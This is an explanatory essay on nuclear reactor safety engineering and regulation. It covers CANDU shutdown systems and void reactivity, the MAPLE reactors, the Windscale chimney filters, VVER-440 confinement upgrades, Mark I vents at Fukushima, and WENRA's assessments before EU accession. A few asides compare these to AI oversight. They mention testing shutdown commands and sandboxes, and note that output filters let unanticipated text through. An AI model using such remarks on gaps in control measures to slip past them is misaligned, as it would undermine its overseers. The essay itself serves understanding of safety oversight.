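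Both shutdown systems in the newer plants use computers, so a programming error could in principle affect both. AECL and the utility Ontario Hydro therefore developed two methods for checking the programs mathematically against their specifications. By 1994 AECL had nearly finished testing the individual parts of the software for three reactors at Wolsong in South Korea. It had found no errors in the mathematically checked part, but a few where the software connected to the hardware.

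### How reliable each system has to be

Canadian rules require each shutdown system to be unavailable for less than one thousandth of the time, or about eight hours a year. A plant has to demonstrate this, and it can because operators can test much of the system while the reactor is running. According to Bereznai, a test can drop a single rod part of the way, or feed a false reading into one channel to see whether it trips. AECL combined such results with calculations of how component failures could add up. It also required each trip signal to meet the same target on its own, although the rules require two different signals for most accidents. Operators are not allowed to run the reactor at power if they know that either system is unavailable.

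The rules have also limited how often the shutdown systems should have to prevent a serious release. Charak and Kier report a limit of one serious failure of the ordinary equipment per three years of operation. The regulator set the limit that high partly because a few years of operation could show whether a plant met it.

In return, the regulator accepted that at least one of two suitable systems would work, so the designers did not have to analyze what would happen if the reactor failed to shut down. Canada had adopted this approach in the early 1970s because the regulator considered such analyses too speculative to rely on. The more independent the two systems are, the further the chance of both failing falls below one in a thousand.

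AI developers can also test a shutdown command or a sandbox regularly, but they have no figure like 2.5β for how much the control must be able to stop, or how quickly.

### Pickering A, built before the rule

The four Pickering A reactors first started up between 1971 and 1973, according to Johal and Tin's *Review of Pickering 'A' As-Built Design Against Current Regulations and Standards*. They had fast shutdown rods but no liquid injection. Operators could also drain the heavy water from the reactor vessel, but this was too slow for a large pipe break. Canada had no general policy of making old plants meet new standards, so the reactors kept running in this form.

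After Chernobyl, the Ontario government commissioned a safety review of its reactors. Ontario Hydro had to work out what would happen at Pickering A if a large pipe broke and the reactor did not shut down, an analysis that newer plants could avoid under the rule on two shutdown systems. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States independently analysed how the fuel channels would burst.

In the 1987 calculation, molten fuel reaches the wall of a channel and bursts it within half a second. Steam from the burst channels then pushes the heavy-water moderator away from the fuel, and without a moderator the chain reaction stops. Steam could not have displaced Chernobyl's moderator this way because it was solid graphite. The fuel in a CANDU is also spaced close to the best distance for sustaining the reaction, so most damage to the layout weakens the reaction.

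Ontario Hydro calculated that pressure in the building would peak at 160 kilopascals if 190 channels burst within 2.5 seconds, and at 180 if 390 did. Both exceeded the design pressure of 142, but the utility concluded that at worst the top of the concrete dome might crack slightly, and that the public would receive no more radiation than in the worst double failure the plant already had to allow for.

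Critics called the analysis speculative. In 2007 Luxat, who had published on the original work in 1988, argued that it had been too pessimistic. For example, much of the steam would condense in the cold heavy water, which would cut the three calculated peaks to between 137 and 160 kilopascals. If the channels burst over 20 seconds instead of 2.5, which he thought more realistic, all three peaks would fall below the design pressure. Later experiments supported his account of how quickly hot channels burst, but none reproduced a failure to shut down, and nobody has tested the whole sequence at full scale.

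The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission still uses this argument as a second line of defence. One of its directors said in 2015 that if the shutdown systems failed, damage to the reactor would end the reaction without serious danger to the public. That may be right, and the destruction of part of the core at NRX helped end the accident there. But the owner would still lose the reactor, and public safety would then depend on the building.

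Despite the 1987 result, the regulator required Pickering A's shutdown system to be enhanced by the end of 1997. Harvie (2000), in *Regulatory Aspects of Return to Service of Pickering-A*, notes that Ontario Hydro shut down all four reactors at about that date, as part of a wider plan to raise standards at its other plants. A Senate of Canada committee report on the proposed restart described the work as an upgrade of the fast shutdown system. The upgrade added separate detectors and trip circuits but used the existing rods, so jammed rods would still have defeated both sets of circuits. It reduced the risk that no signal would reach the rods, but it did not give Pickering A the two different methods of shutdown that newer CANDUs have.

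### A larger flaw than the regulator had thought

The case for relying on fast shutdown depends on engineers knowing how strongly the core will react. In 2009 an internal document from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission became public after Greenpeace requested it under Canada's access-to-information law. According to Electricity Forum, the Commission's staff had underestimated by 50% a number used to measure the effect of losing coolant. The document, a draft probably written in 2007, warned that plants might have to run below full power indefinitely, and that the regulator and the utilities might spend considerable resources on the problem without fully resolving it.

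According to Luxat, the 1987 analysis assumed that losing all the coolant would add 13.4 thousandths of reactivity, then the top of the range of uncertainty. By 2007 the best estimate was 13.6. Luxat presents this as a marginal change, and for the 1987 analysis it was, but it also means that what had been a pessimistic value was now the expected one.

Ageing reduces the margins further. Rzentkowski said the tubes that carry coolant through the core sag after long use, which would worsen the surge in an accident. He named Pickering and Darlington, both in Ontario, as the first plants where the Commission would consider cutting the power.

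He told critics that the shutdown systems would still stop the reaction before it grew large enough to overheat the fuel, and said he was "absolutely confident" that the design posed no risk. Greenpeace's Shawn-Patrick Stensil called the positive feedback "the Achilles heel of Candu" and noted that most of the world's operators had chosen reactors without it.

Rzentkowski's confidence is consistent with the document's warning. Even with a 50% error, the rods can remove far more reactivity than they need to stop the surge. The error matters more for timing, because a stronger effect makes the power rise faster and leaves the rods less time to act before the fuel overheats. Running at lower power restores some of that time, because the fuel starts out cooler and the surge starts from a lower level, but the utility generates less electricity.

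A regulator can impose such a limit without rebuilding anything, so it is a useful fallback when the estimate of a flaw changes. But someone has to notice that the old estimate is wrong, and here the staff found their own mistake after the reactors had been running for decades.

Canada has not abandoned the design. *Submission to the CNSC Public Hearing on Ontario Power Generation's Application* (Nijhawan, 2026) addresses a proposal to refurbish Pickering units 5 to 8 and extend their licence by ten years. The Commission scheduled a hearing on the proposal for October 2026.

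### Why the CANDU 3 had trouble with American rules

When AECL's American subsidiary sought approval for the CANDU 3, it faced General Design Criterion 11, which requires that "in the power operating range" the core's own immediate feedback "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity". Good shutdown equipment does not satisfy this rule, because the rule concerns what the core does before any equipment acts.

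The NRC's staff judged compliance partly by the power coefficient, which combines all the effects of a change in power, while the void coefficient covers only one. In a CANDU at normal power, the power coefficient is just below zero, because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, and this slightly outweighs the effect of thinner coolant. Charak and Kier report that in the CANDU 3 it would turn slightly positive between 105% and 115% of full power, as water began to boil at the ends of the channels. If the "operating range" extends up to the power at which the reactor trips, the design might break the rule. Charak and Kier add that CANDUs had run for twenty years or more without any sign of uncontrollable instability from this cause.

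Luxat's comparison with the pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, helps explain the rule. If high pressure shoots a control rod out of such a reactor, the power can rise fivefold in 6 thousandths of a second. No shutdown system could act in that time, so the core has to limit the surge by itself. The same rise takes a CANDU about 1.8 seconds. Luxat concludes that well-engineered reactors of one type are not inherently safer than those of another.

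He is right that a slower core gives equipment a chance to work. But whatever the core's speed, the feedback that the American rule requires in the core needs no testing or repair, and it cannot be out of service for eight hours a year.

The NRC applied its rules flexibly. In the NRC's *Issues Pertaining to the Advanced Reactor (PRISM, MHTGR, and PIUS)* (1993), its advisory committee on reactor safety called a positive void coefficient a significant concern that should not necessarily disqualify a design. The applicant would have to show that the resulting accidents were acceptable or that other features dealt with them. The committee also told the NRC's staff to state the criteria they would use to decide. Chilk (1993), in *Issues Pertaining to the Advanced Reactor (PRISM, MHTGR, and PIUS)*, recorded that the commissioners approved the staff's position and agreed that the CANDU 3 did not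 need a prototype.

The question was still open in December 1994, when a committee reviewing the NRC's research listed the void coefficient among three fundamental issues that needed another look. In a letter that month, the NRC (1994) said its staff would continue limited work on void reactivity and the reliability of the shutdown systems, and asked for missing parts of the application. The NRC never certified the design.

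AECL could have changed the core instead. *The Use of Depleted Uranium for the Reduction of Void Reactivity*, by three of its own engineers (Dastur, Chan and Bowslaugh, 1992), reported that a neutron absorber in the inner part of each fuel bundle could reduce or even eliminate the effect of losing coolant. The fuel would then need extra uranium-235 to make up for the absorber. But one of the original reasons for the CANDU was that it could run on natural uranium, which made Canada independent of foreign enrichment plants. Canada kept that fuel and relied on better shutdown systems. As with the RBMK, the flaw came partly from choosing cheaper or more convenient fuel.

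### MAPLE: a core that contradicted its designers

AECL was less successful with MAPLE, a pair of small reactors it built to produce medical isotopes. Its engineers had predicted a negative power coefficient, which means a rise in power would tend to correct itself, but they measured a positive one on the finished reactor. AECL abandoned both reactors in May 2008 after spending more than $500 million, according to Electricity Forum, and the decision led to an isotope supply crisis.

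A positive coefficient alone did not have to end the project, since Canada already licensed power reactors with positive feedback. AECL could have asked to run MAPLE at a fraction of its intended power. It could then have raised the power in small steps, measured the feedback at each one, and shown that the shutdown systems could handle several times the measured effect. The isotope shortage was a good reason to consider this.

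AECL had not explained why its prediction was wrong. This was a problem because engineers can measure how a reactor behaves in normal operation, but they have to calculate how it would behave in most serious accidents. If their calculation gives the wrong sign for an ordinary change in power, its results for an accident are hard to trust. In the CANDU case, the Commission's staff had misjudged the size of the effect, but they knew its direction and cause, so they could estimate how much margin remained. An AI model that behaves in ways its developers did not predict and cannot explain is closer to MAPLE than to a CANDU.

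AECL could still have justified limited operation if it could have shown, without relying on the disputed calculation, that the shutdown systems were fast enough to stop any plausible power surge. This would have been easiest to show at very low power, but the reactors would also have produced the fewest isotopes at that level.

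## Barriers and vents added to reactors with weak enclosures

A shutdown system stops the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay. An hour after shutdown, the fuel still produces more than 1% of its full-power heat, enough to melt it if the cooling fails. How much radioactive material then reaches the public depends on what surrounds the core.

An enclosure has to hold pressure, because escaping coolant turns to steam and the metal around overheated fuel reacts with steam to make hydrogen. It also has to leak very little while passing the decay heat to something outside, or the water inside keeps boiling and the pressure climbs until a wall or a seal gives way. These requirements conflict, because every cooling pipe needs a hole in the wall, leaks grow with the pressure, and the quickest way to lower the pressure is to let some of the gas out.

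The Windscale piles could hold no pressure. The VVER-440/230 had leaky rooms designed for small pipe breaks, and the American Mark I containment is strong but small. Engineers added filters, condensers or vents to all three designs, some during construction and some decades later.

### Filters on the Windscale chimneys

Fans cooled each Windscale pile by blowing air through it and out of a chimney 120 metres high. If the fuel caught fire, this air would carry radioactive material outside. Terence Price, who joined the Harwell research laboratory in 1947, calculated how far such a fire would spread contamination. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Leonard Owen, the chairman of the piles' design committee, told Price: "Two tons of air go up chimney every second. Can't filter that."

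Price's warning reached Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, who came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then construction was too far along to put the filters at the base of the chimneys, so the builders put them at the top. Staff in the office of Christopher Hinton, who oversaw the construction, called the filters Cockcroft's follies.

When Pile 1 burned in October 1957, the filters caught an estimated 95% of the radioactive dust, according to *Windscale*, a history by the NDA, the public body responsible for decommissioning the site. If so, about 20 times as much dust would have escaped without them. The estimate is hard to check because the pile had few instruments. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, had to work out the releases from traces in the environment, so researchers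 know more about what escaped than about what the filters caught.

Garland and Wakeford found that significant emissions lasted from the afternoon of 10 October until noon the next day. Emissions peaked in the evening and early hours and again between about 06:00 and 10:30, and the two peaks were probably of similar size. The main radioactive substances released were iodine-131, caesium-137 and polonium-210. Garland and Wakeford could estimate each of these releases to within a factor of about two, and they raised the earlier figures because the plume had spread further east than others had accepted. Their estimate for iodine-131 is 1,800 terabecquerels, or 1,800 trillion decays per second.

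So much iodine escaped because a dust filter traps particles, but the burning fuel gave off iodine as a vapour. *Airborne Radioiodine* describes it as elemental iodine, possibly with some in organic compounds such as methyl iodide. Similarly, filters on an AI model's output stop the kinds of text that developers prepared them for but may let other kinds through.

The firefighting also put the filters at risk. When the staff first considered using water, they feared it would cause a hydrogen explosion and blow the filters out. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, first tried carbon dioxide, which had little effect, and then water. The fire died only after he also switched off the blowers, which had been cooling the firefighters and feeding the flames.

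A ban on local milk reduced people's exposure to iodine that had escaped the filters. Iodine-131 falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it is most dangerous to young children. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials set a limit for milk that should have kept a child's thyroid dose below 200 milligray. The ban lasted about six weeks along the worst-affected 20 kilometres of coast, and about three million litres of milk was poured away in all.

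A fully effective ban would have cut the total thyroid dose in Cumbria, the surrounding county, by about half. But some children evidently still drank contaminated milk. The highest measured dose was 160 milligray, and children who were not measured may have received up to 360.

McNally and colleagues then looked for thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020 among 56,086 people born in Cumbria from 1950 to 1958. In the two most contaminated areas, they found five cases among 4,709 births. The rate was 0.68 times that in the rest of the county, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 1.56. The result is little evidence of harm, but it is also compatible with a 50% increase. Earlier calculations predicted only about eight extra cases in the affected parts of Cumbria, too few for such a study to detect reliably.

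### The VVER-440/230, designed for small pipe breaks

Unlike the piles, the VVER-440/230 has a closed cooling circuit. Its designers ruled out a sudden, complete break in the main pipes, which are 500 millimetres across, or in the 200-millimetre line to the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. They planned instead for a break in a smaller pipe connected to the main ones. According to WENRA, a throttle at each connection limited the leak to what would escape through a 32-millimetre hole.

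The designers sized the emergency cooling and the confinement for that hole. A 200-millimetre pipe has about 39 times the hole's cross-section, and a 500-millimetre pipe about 244 times. A complete break doubles the opening, because water escapes from both ends.

The reactor's great advantage is that it heats up slowly when something fails, because it holds more than twice as much coolant per megawatt as any Western plant. Fires at Greifswald in East Germany in 1975 and in Armenia in 1982 each knocked out all the key safety functions of a unit for several hours, but neither released radioactivity. The extra water helps less if a main pipe breaks, because the circuit empties quickly and the extra water produces more steam for the confinement to hold.

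Bohunice V1 in Slovakia, which had two of these reactors, received the most thorough upgrade. WENRA counted more than 1,200 modifications by 2000. Engineers replaced the reactor protection system, redesigned the emergency power supply, corrected most of the faults in the capacity and separation of the safety systems, and arranged backup electricity from a nearby hydroelectric plant. In 1993 they also heated the reactor vessels to reverse some of the brittleness that neutrons had caused in the steel.

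The main additions to the confinement were jet condensers, which send steam into water. The steam condenses to roughly a thousandth of its volume, which lowers the pressure. Engineers also improved the flaps that vent the confinement and sealed it better, cutting leakage by a factor of about 100.

Kozloduy in Bulgaria had four older VVER-440s. Units 3 and 4 were better than the standard 440/230 from the start, with three sets of safety systems instead of two and a low-pressure emergency cooling system. But the pumps for emergency cooling and for the confinement sprays were in the same room, where one fire or flood might disable both. WENRA judged in 2000 that Kozloduy was at least three years behind Bohunice. Leakage from the confinement had fallen tenfold but was still excessive.

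Some improvements required new safety analysis of other parts of the plant. Planning for a bigger pipe break also means planning for more cold emergency water reaching a hot reactor vessel, and the sudden cooling could crack a brittle vessel. Kozloduy therefore needed a new analysis of its vessels when it extended its plans to 200-millimetre breaks.

### Why the largest pipe break remained in doubt

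For breaks up to 200 millimetres, both plants used conservative analyses, which give each uncertain quantity a pessimistic value. For the complete break of a 500-millimetre pipe, they relied on best-estimate analyses, which use realistic values and so leave less room for error.

They also argued that a large pipe would leak noticeably before it broke. The main pipes are made of tough stainless steel, so a crack should go through the wall and leak long before the pipe breaks. If instruments detect the leak, operators can shut the reactor down in time. Western practice called for three independent, fast and reliable leak detection systems. Kozloduy had two suitable systems and was considering a third. WENRA was more satisfied with this argument than with the similar one made for the first-generation RBMKs. It considered the pipework at Bohunice adequately protected, and said the same would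 be true of Kozloduy once the plant had its third system.

Even so, WENRA's members remained concerned that the confinement at both plants might not cope if a large pipe broke. They acknowledged that no nuclear power plant had ever had such a break. Western designers plan for one anyway, and a building that can withstand it can also withstand many lesser accidents that nobody has analysed.

Bohunice had the stronger case because its engineers had tested the jet condensers and the flaps, and the owner's analysis found that even a 500-millimetre break would not greatly challenge the confinement. WENRA called the approach consistent but noted that the margins for keeping radioactive material inside were smaller than in Western reactors. It said Bohunice V1 should match Western plants of its age if a solution could be found for the largest break.

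Kozloduy planned a different device, a jet vortex condenser that discharges through a pool of water. In 2000 WENRA still wanted confirmation that the condenser would perform as claimed, and proof that it had no unwanted side effects across the whole range of accident conditions.

The plant installed the condensers on Units 3 and 4 in 2001 and 2002. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Kozloduy*, an article that also argued against the early closure demanded by the European Union, leakage had by then fallen more than 35-fold and the emergency cooling could handle breaks up to 500 millimetres. Outside reviewers broadly supported this account of the upgrades. An IAEA mission in 2002 concluded that the units had been improved as much as plants of similar age elsewhere. In 2003, European experts found that Bulgaria had adequately addressed all of the EU's earlier recommendations.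 These reviews considerably weaken WENRA's objection, though an expert review is not a full-scale test of the condenser.

An accident that melts the core is harder for both plants to contain. After a pipe break, sprays and other systems can lower the pressure in the confinement below that of the outside air, so air leaks in and little radioactive material leaks out, but only while those systems work. At Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, part of the core melted, and a strong containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. WENRA thought the VVER-440/230 could not feasibly be given a comparable containment, but that the reactor's slow response to accidents partly made up for this.

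### The 440/213 and its full-scale tests

The next model, the VVER-440/213, had safety systems designed for the complete break of a main pipe. In one of them, called a bubbler condenser, steam from the break enters a tower, where it bubbles through trays of water and condenses. No Western plant had this exact system, so regulators wanted more than calculations and model tests.

An EU-sponsored project therefore tested the condenser at full scale for a large pipe break. Engineers ran the main tests in Russia and complementary ones in the Czech and Slovak Republics, and the results applied to plants such as Paks in Hungary. The tests showed that the condenser could withstand the forces of such a break and keep working. In 2000 engineers still had to test it for smaller breaks and for a broken steam line, and nobody had investigated how it would behave after a core melted.

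| | 440/230 as built | Bohunice V1, upgraded | Kozloduy 3 and 4, upgraded | 440/213 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest break in the main safety analysis | 32 mm equivalent | 200 mm | 200 mm, under review in 2000 | 500 mm |
| Device that condenses steam | None | Jet condensers | Jet vortex condensers | Bubbler condenser |
| Leakage | Very high | About 100 times lower | More than 35 times lower | Somewhat above Western levels |
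| Evidence for a 500 mm break | None | Best-estimate analysis, tests of key parts | Analysis and expert reviews | Full-scale tests |

The large difference in the last row comes from the original design. The 440/213 was built with a strong enough enclosure, so engineers only had to confirm that one device worked. For the older model, they had to show that several additions would work together in rooms not designed for such an accident.

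### The Mark I: strong, but small

General Electric's Mark I containment also relies on water to condense steam. The reactor sits inside the drywell, a steel vessel shaped like an upside-down light bulb. Large pipes connect the drywell to the wetwell, a ring-shaped chamber half full of water. If a pipe in the reactor system breaks, steam rushes into the water and condenses, so the containment can be much smaller than one that has to hold all the steam.

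But hydrogen does not condense. The tubes around the fuel are made of a zirconium alloy, and very hot zirconium reacts with steam to produce hydrogen. According to the NRC's staff, the core of a boiling water reactor contains about three times as much zirconium as that of a pressurised water reactor. A given amount of gas produces more pressure in a smaller space, so a small containment that can handle a broken pipe may still fail after the core melts.

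Operators fill a Mark I containment with nitrogen so that hydrogen cannot burn inside it. However, according to the NRC's *Issue 157 containment performance*, plants may let air in from 24 hours before a shutdown until 24 hours after a start-up, so that people can enter. Nitrogen does not lower the pressure in the containment, and it cannot stop hydrogen that has leaked out from burning.

In 2012 the NRC's staff simulated a long power failure at a Mark I plant. In the simulation, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam keeps the fuel covered with water but stops after about 18 hours. Five hours later the water level drops below the top of the core. At 25.5 hours the pressure in the drywell is more than 80 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, and the seal around the drywell's lid begins to leak. The molten core breaks through the reactor vessel and falls onto the containment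 floor at 37 hours, almost 12 hours after the leak began.

### The hardened vent of 1989

A vent lets operators lower the pressure before a seal or wall fails. They accept a smaller, controlled release to keep the containment usable. It is best to vent from the wetwell instead of directly from the drywell, because gas from the drywell then has to bubble through water, which traps much of the radioactive dust.

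American Mark I plants could already vent, but only through the ducts of a low-pressure filter system. Robert Dennig, who headed the NRC's containment and ventilation branch, told a committee of outside experts that the NRC had judged this route unreliable and too weak for the pressures after an accident (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Subcommittee on Fukushima*, 2012). A "hardened" vent is a pipe that can reliably take higher pressure.

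The staff had proposed a package of improvements:

- a hardened vent
- better equipment for lowering the pressure in the reactor vessel
- another water supply for the reactor and the drywell sprays
- better emergency procedures and training

In 1989 the NRC's commissioners approved the vent and left the other measures to a separate review of each plant. The NRC then sent owners a letter encouraging them to install it. At the 2012 hearing a committee member asked whether these vents could withstand an earthquake, and Dennig said they could not. The NRC had written in its letter that the vents should withstand burning or exploding hydrogen, but Dennig did not know whether anyone had checked the calculations.

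Separating the vent from the water supply was a weakness. If molten fuel spreads across a dry floor, it can reach the drywell's steel wall and melt a hole in it, whatever the pressure inside. Water on the floor prevents this, cools the drywell and traps radioactive dust. The staff's 2012 simulations compared combinations of venting and water, where "water" means spraying the core so that the water drains to the floor after the vessel fails.

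| Measures in the simulation | Share of the core's caesium released in 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Neither vent nor water | 1.32% |
| Wetwell vent only | 0.46% |
| Water only | 0.38% |
| Wetwell vent and water | 0.34% |

A vent alone cuts the release by about two thirds, even though operators open it on purpose. Water alone cuts it slightly more. When water is used, adding a vent changes the caesium release only a little, but it still prevents the lid seal from leaking, which keeps most of the hydrogen out of the surrounding reactor building.

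### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors, five of them with Mark I containments. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running on 11 March 2011 when an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, but some of Unit 3's batteries kept working for more than a day.

The plant had hardened vents, but their valves needed electricity or compressed air to open. A disc in each vent line also had to burst, which happened only at about the containment's design pressure. At Unit 1 the pressure passed that level around midnight. Workers studied the drawings by torchlight for a way to open the valves by hand, and waited for word that people living nearby had left. They set out at about 09:00 on 12 March. One team opened the first valve, but radiation turned back the team that went to the second.

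Workers connected a portable air compressor, and the pressure fell at about 14:30, more than 14 hours after it had passed the design level. Just over an hour later, the reactor building exploded. Hydrogen had leaked out of the containment, probably through the lid seal and other places, and collected in the air under the roof.

Unit 3 exploded on 14 March, although workers had vented it the day before. The blasts wrecked hoses and cables that crews had laid to cool neighbouring reactors. Unit 4 exploded on 15 March, although its reactor held no fuel. Hydrogen vented from Unit 3 had most likely flowed into Unit 4's building through their connected exhaust pipes. American rules now require new vents to be designed to limit such flow between units.

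At Unit 2, workers could never confirm that the vent had opened. Its building did not explode, probably because the blast at Unit 1 had knocked out a wall panel and let the hydrogen escape. But the containment leaked directly, releasing a great deal of radioactive material on 15 March.

It is hard to tell how much earlier venting would have helped. It would probably have reduced leakage through the seals and made it easier to pump in water, because low-pressure pumps cannot push water into a reactor at high pressure. But the cores would still have needed that water. The main problem was access to the vents, because the accident that made them necessary had also removed the power, air and safe working conditions people needed to open them.

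American vents had a similar weakness. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* complained that "the hardened containment vents would work during accidents, unless the accidents happened." In March 2012 the NRC ordered owners of Mark I and the similar Mark II plants to have vents that work without normal power, but it did not yet require those vents to survive the heat, pressure and radiation after a core melts.

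### What a filter adds to a vent

The Union of Concerned Scientists also objected that the hardened pipes bypassed the plants' existing filters. Engineers had routed the pipes straight to the atmosphere to avoid the weak ducts. As a result, plants had to filter the gas from normal operation and from the accidents their designers had planned for, but not the far more radioactive gas from a worse accident.

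Filters for such gas already existed. Barsebäck in Sweden used a huge cylinder of gravel to condense steam and catch dust. Later Swedish filters used venturi scrubbers, in which vented gas speeds up through narrow underwater throats and its pressure drops, drawing in water as fine droplets. Radioactive particles hit the droplets and stay in the water. Chemicals dissolved in the water can hold elemental iodine, the vapour that escaped at Windscale, though organic iodine is harder to catch.

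Engineers describe a filter by its decontamination factor, the amount of a substance going in divided by the amount coming out. The 95% estimate for dust at Windscale corresponds to a factor of 20. A filter with a factor of 1,000 would let through 0.1%. These factors don't apply to xenon and krypton, which pass through water and filters almost freely because they hardly react with anything.

A filter also treats only the gas that reaches it. It is of little or no use in several kinds of accident:

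- Molten fuel burns a hole in the drywell wall.
- Seals leak before anyone opens the vent.
- The valves will not open.
- A broken pipe carries steam from the reactor directly outside the containment, which engineers call a bypass.

The Mark II shows how much a vent's value depends on the path the gas is likely to take. Around 1989 the NRC's staff found that the most important Mark II accidents involved an early failure in which the gas did not pass through the wetwell's water. A vent would then release so much radioactive material that the staff considered it worthwhile only with an external filter. They did not recommend vents for these plants in general. After Fukushima the NRC ordered vents for them anyway, without filters, and Dennig told the committee in 2012 that the earlier finding should be re-examined.

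By then, foreign plants were well ahead of American ones in adding filters to their vents. Of the 44 foreign boiling water reactors that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff surveyed, 13 had working filters and the owners of another 25 had committed to install them. In November 2012 the staff recommended filters for American Mark I and II plants, but the commissioners did not order them.

The staff argued that operators who expect a fairly clean release can vent earlier and keep the pressure low, so that less hydrogen leaks through the seals into the reactor building. At Fukushima Unit 1, workers waited for an evacuation before going to open the valves. A filter might have shortened that wait, but they would still have needed a way to open the valves without power.

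## How nuclear regulators judged the risk that remained

Knowing that a filter works does not settle whether a regulator should require one. Nor can engineering calculations alone settle whether a reactor is safe enough to run after a retrofit. Regulators and governments have used quite different tests to decide. Some compared the reactor with others of its age, some asked whether they could afford a full repair, and American regulators weighed the cost of each improvement against the harm it would prevent. The same reactor can do well on one test and badly on another.

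### Comparison with Western plants of the same age

In the late 1990s, seven countries with nuclear power plants were preparing to join the European Union. WENRA, a group of the heads of ten Western European nuclear regulators, offered governments a collective opinion on how safe those plants were. The first version, in March 1999, relied on what members had learned from assistance programmes, which was too little to judge some of the plants. Before the second version, in October 2000, members met the plants' regulators and operators and set up a task force on the VVER-440/230 reactor.

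WENRA compared each plant with current Western practice on the known safety issues. It did not assess any plant's safety in detail, because it regarded that as the job of each country's own regulator.

| Plant | Type | Could it match Western plants of its age? | Main concern | National regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | VVER-440/230 | Not yet at an acceptable level; much more time and effort needed | Confinement after a large pipe break | Too little independence and money |
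| Ignalina 1–2, Lithuania | RBMK-1500 | Not realistically | Confinement, especially in a severe accident | Much improved, but short of resources |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | VVER-440/230 | Yes, if one problem could be solved | Confinement after a large pipe break | Comparable with Western practice |
| Paks 1–4, Hungary | VVER-440/213 | Yes | Control system still being modernised | Comparable with Western practice |
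| Cernavoda 1, Romania | CANDU 6 | Likened to two plants running in Canada | The owner's finances | Moving towards Western practice |

WENRA declined to compare the plants' calculated risks because the probabilistic safety assessments behind them were "of different depth and quality". In such an assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens and how likely the safety systems are to fail, and combine the results into an expected number of core-damage accidents per year. Leaving out fires and earthquakes makes a plant look safer, so a ranking by calculated risk could have favored the plants with the least thorough assessments. Bulgaria's plants did not even have a safety analysis report, which WENRA called a serious shortcoming.

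The members instead judged whether defence in depth and the physical barriers met the standards widely applied in Western countries. This approach avoids false precision, but it makes it hard for a strength in one area to offset a weakness in another. At Ignalina, engineers had satisfactorily dealt with most of the general concerns about RBMKs and planned to give Unit 2 another independent shutdown system. But nobody could realistically make the confinement comparable with a Western one, so the plant could not meet those standards.

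American regulators had accepted a similar imbalance in their own plants. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Options* (2012), an earlier study of one Mark I reactor estimated a chance of about 75% that the containment would fail after core damage. The NRC had accepted such figures partly because it estimated that core damage itself would be rare. That argument would have been harder to make under WENRA's approach.

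WENRA also judged the regulators, because somebody independent has to confirm that an upgrade does what its owner says. Bulgaria's nuclear safety committee was poorly placed to confirm that Kozloduy's upgrades were sound, even if they were. Some of its members came from organisations that promoted nuclear power and ran the power stations. Budget cuts in 1996 had reduced its staff by about a quarter, to 77, and it paid its staff roughly a fifth of what the nuclear industry did. In February 2000 the Bulgarian cabinet rejected legislation that would have replaced the committee with an independent agency.

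### Closure as a condition of joining the EU

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*, the EU held that first-generation RBMKs and VVER-440/230s could not be brought up to internationally acceptable standards at reasonable cost. It made the early closure of eight reactors a condition of membership: four at Kozloduy, two at Bohunice V1 and two at Ignalina. However, WENRA counted Ignalina's two units among the more advanced RBMKs, so the "first-generation" label fit them poorly.

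Western governments had tried before to get these reactors closed. In return for help with safety reviews at Kozloduy 1 and 2, Bulgaria promised to close all four of its older units by 1998. Slovakia promised to close Bohunice V1 by 2000 in return for German export credits for a newer plant. Both countries later concluded that they were giving up too much for help that came slowly, and they kept the reactors running past the promised dates. The prospect of EU membership gave Western governments more leverage.

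| Reactors | Closure promised in the early 1990s | End of 30-year design life | Actual closure (end of year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 | By 1998 | 2004, 2005 | 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | By 1998 | 2010, 2012 | 2006 |
| Bohunice V1, units 1 and 2 | By 2000 | 2008, 2010 | 2006, 2008 |
| Ignalina 1 and 2 | Before the pressure tubes needed replacing | 2013 | 2004, 2009 |

The EU's judgement about cost is hardest to defend at Bohunice. Slovakia had recently completed its major refurbishment of the two reactors, so the relevant cost was that of the work still to do. WENRA thought only one serious problem remained. The cost of solving it might have been unreasonable, but WENRA did not say so. WENRA's verdict also came too late to influence the decision, because the Slovak government had already announced the closures. The closures of Kozloduy 1 and 2 and Ignalina 1 had also been announced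 by then.

Bulgaria had the strongest grievance. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, says Kozloduy 3 and 4 closed "under protest", the objection being that they were the most modern of the VVER-440/230s concerned and close to the later 440/213. After WENRA's report, reviews by the IAEA in 2002 and by European experts in 2003 largely supported the plant's upgrades, but the reactors still closed in 2006.

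The association also objects that Western governments treated their own design standards as beyond question after Chernobyl, even though the deeper differences were in safety culture, meaning how seriously an organisation takes safety in its daily work. It adds that Russia and Armenia kept running reactors of the same types, and that Russia extended the lives of its oldest ones.

Some of this is convincing, but continued operation in Russia shows only that another government accepted the risk. There were also reasons to keep the closure dates. Despite its favourable reviews, Kozloduy still lacked an enclosure that could cope with a melted core as a Western containment might. WENRA had found too little money set aside for further improvements, and Bulgaria did not reform its regulator until 2003. Deadlines had already been missed in the 1990s, and closure could have been delayed again if the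 EU had reopened the dates each time a new review appeared.

By 2003, however, no technical result Bulgaria could present would have kept Units 3 and 4 open. The closure date was therefore a political commitment rather than a finding about the reactors. The EU may have been right to insist on it, but the closure in 2006 is weak evidence of how dangerous the upgraded units were.

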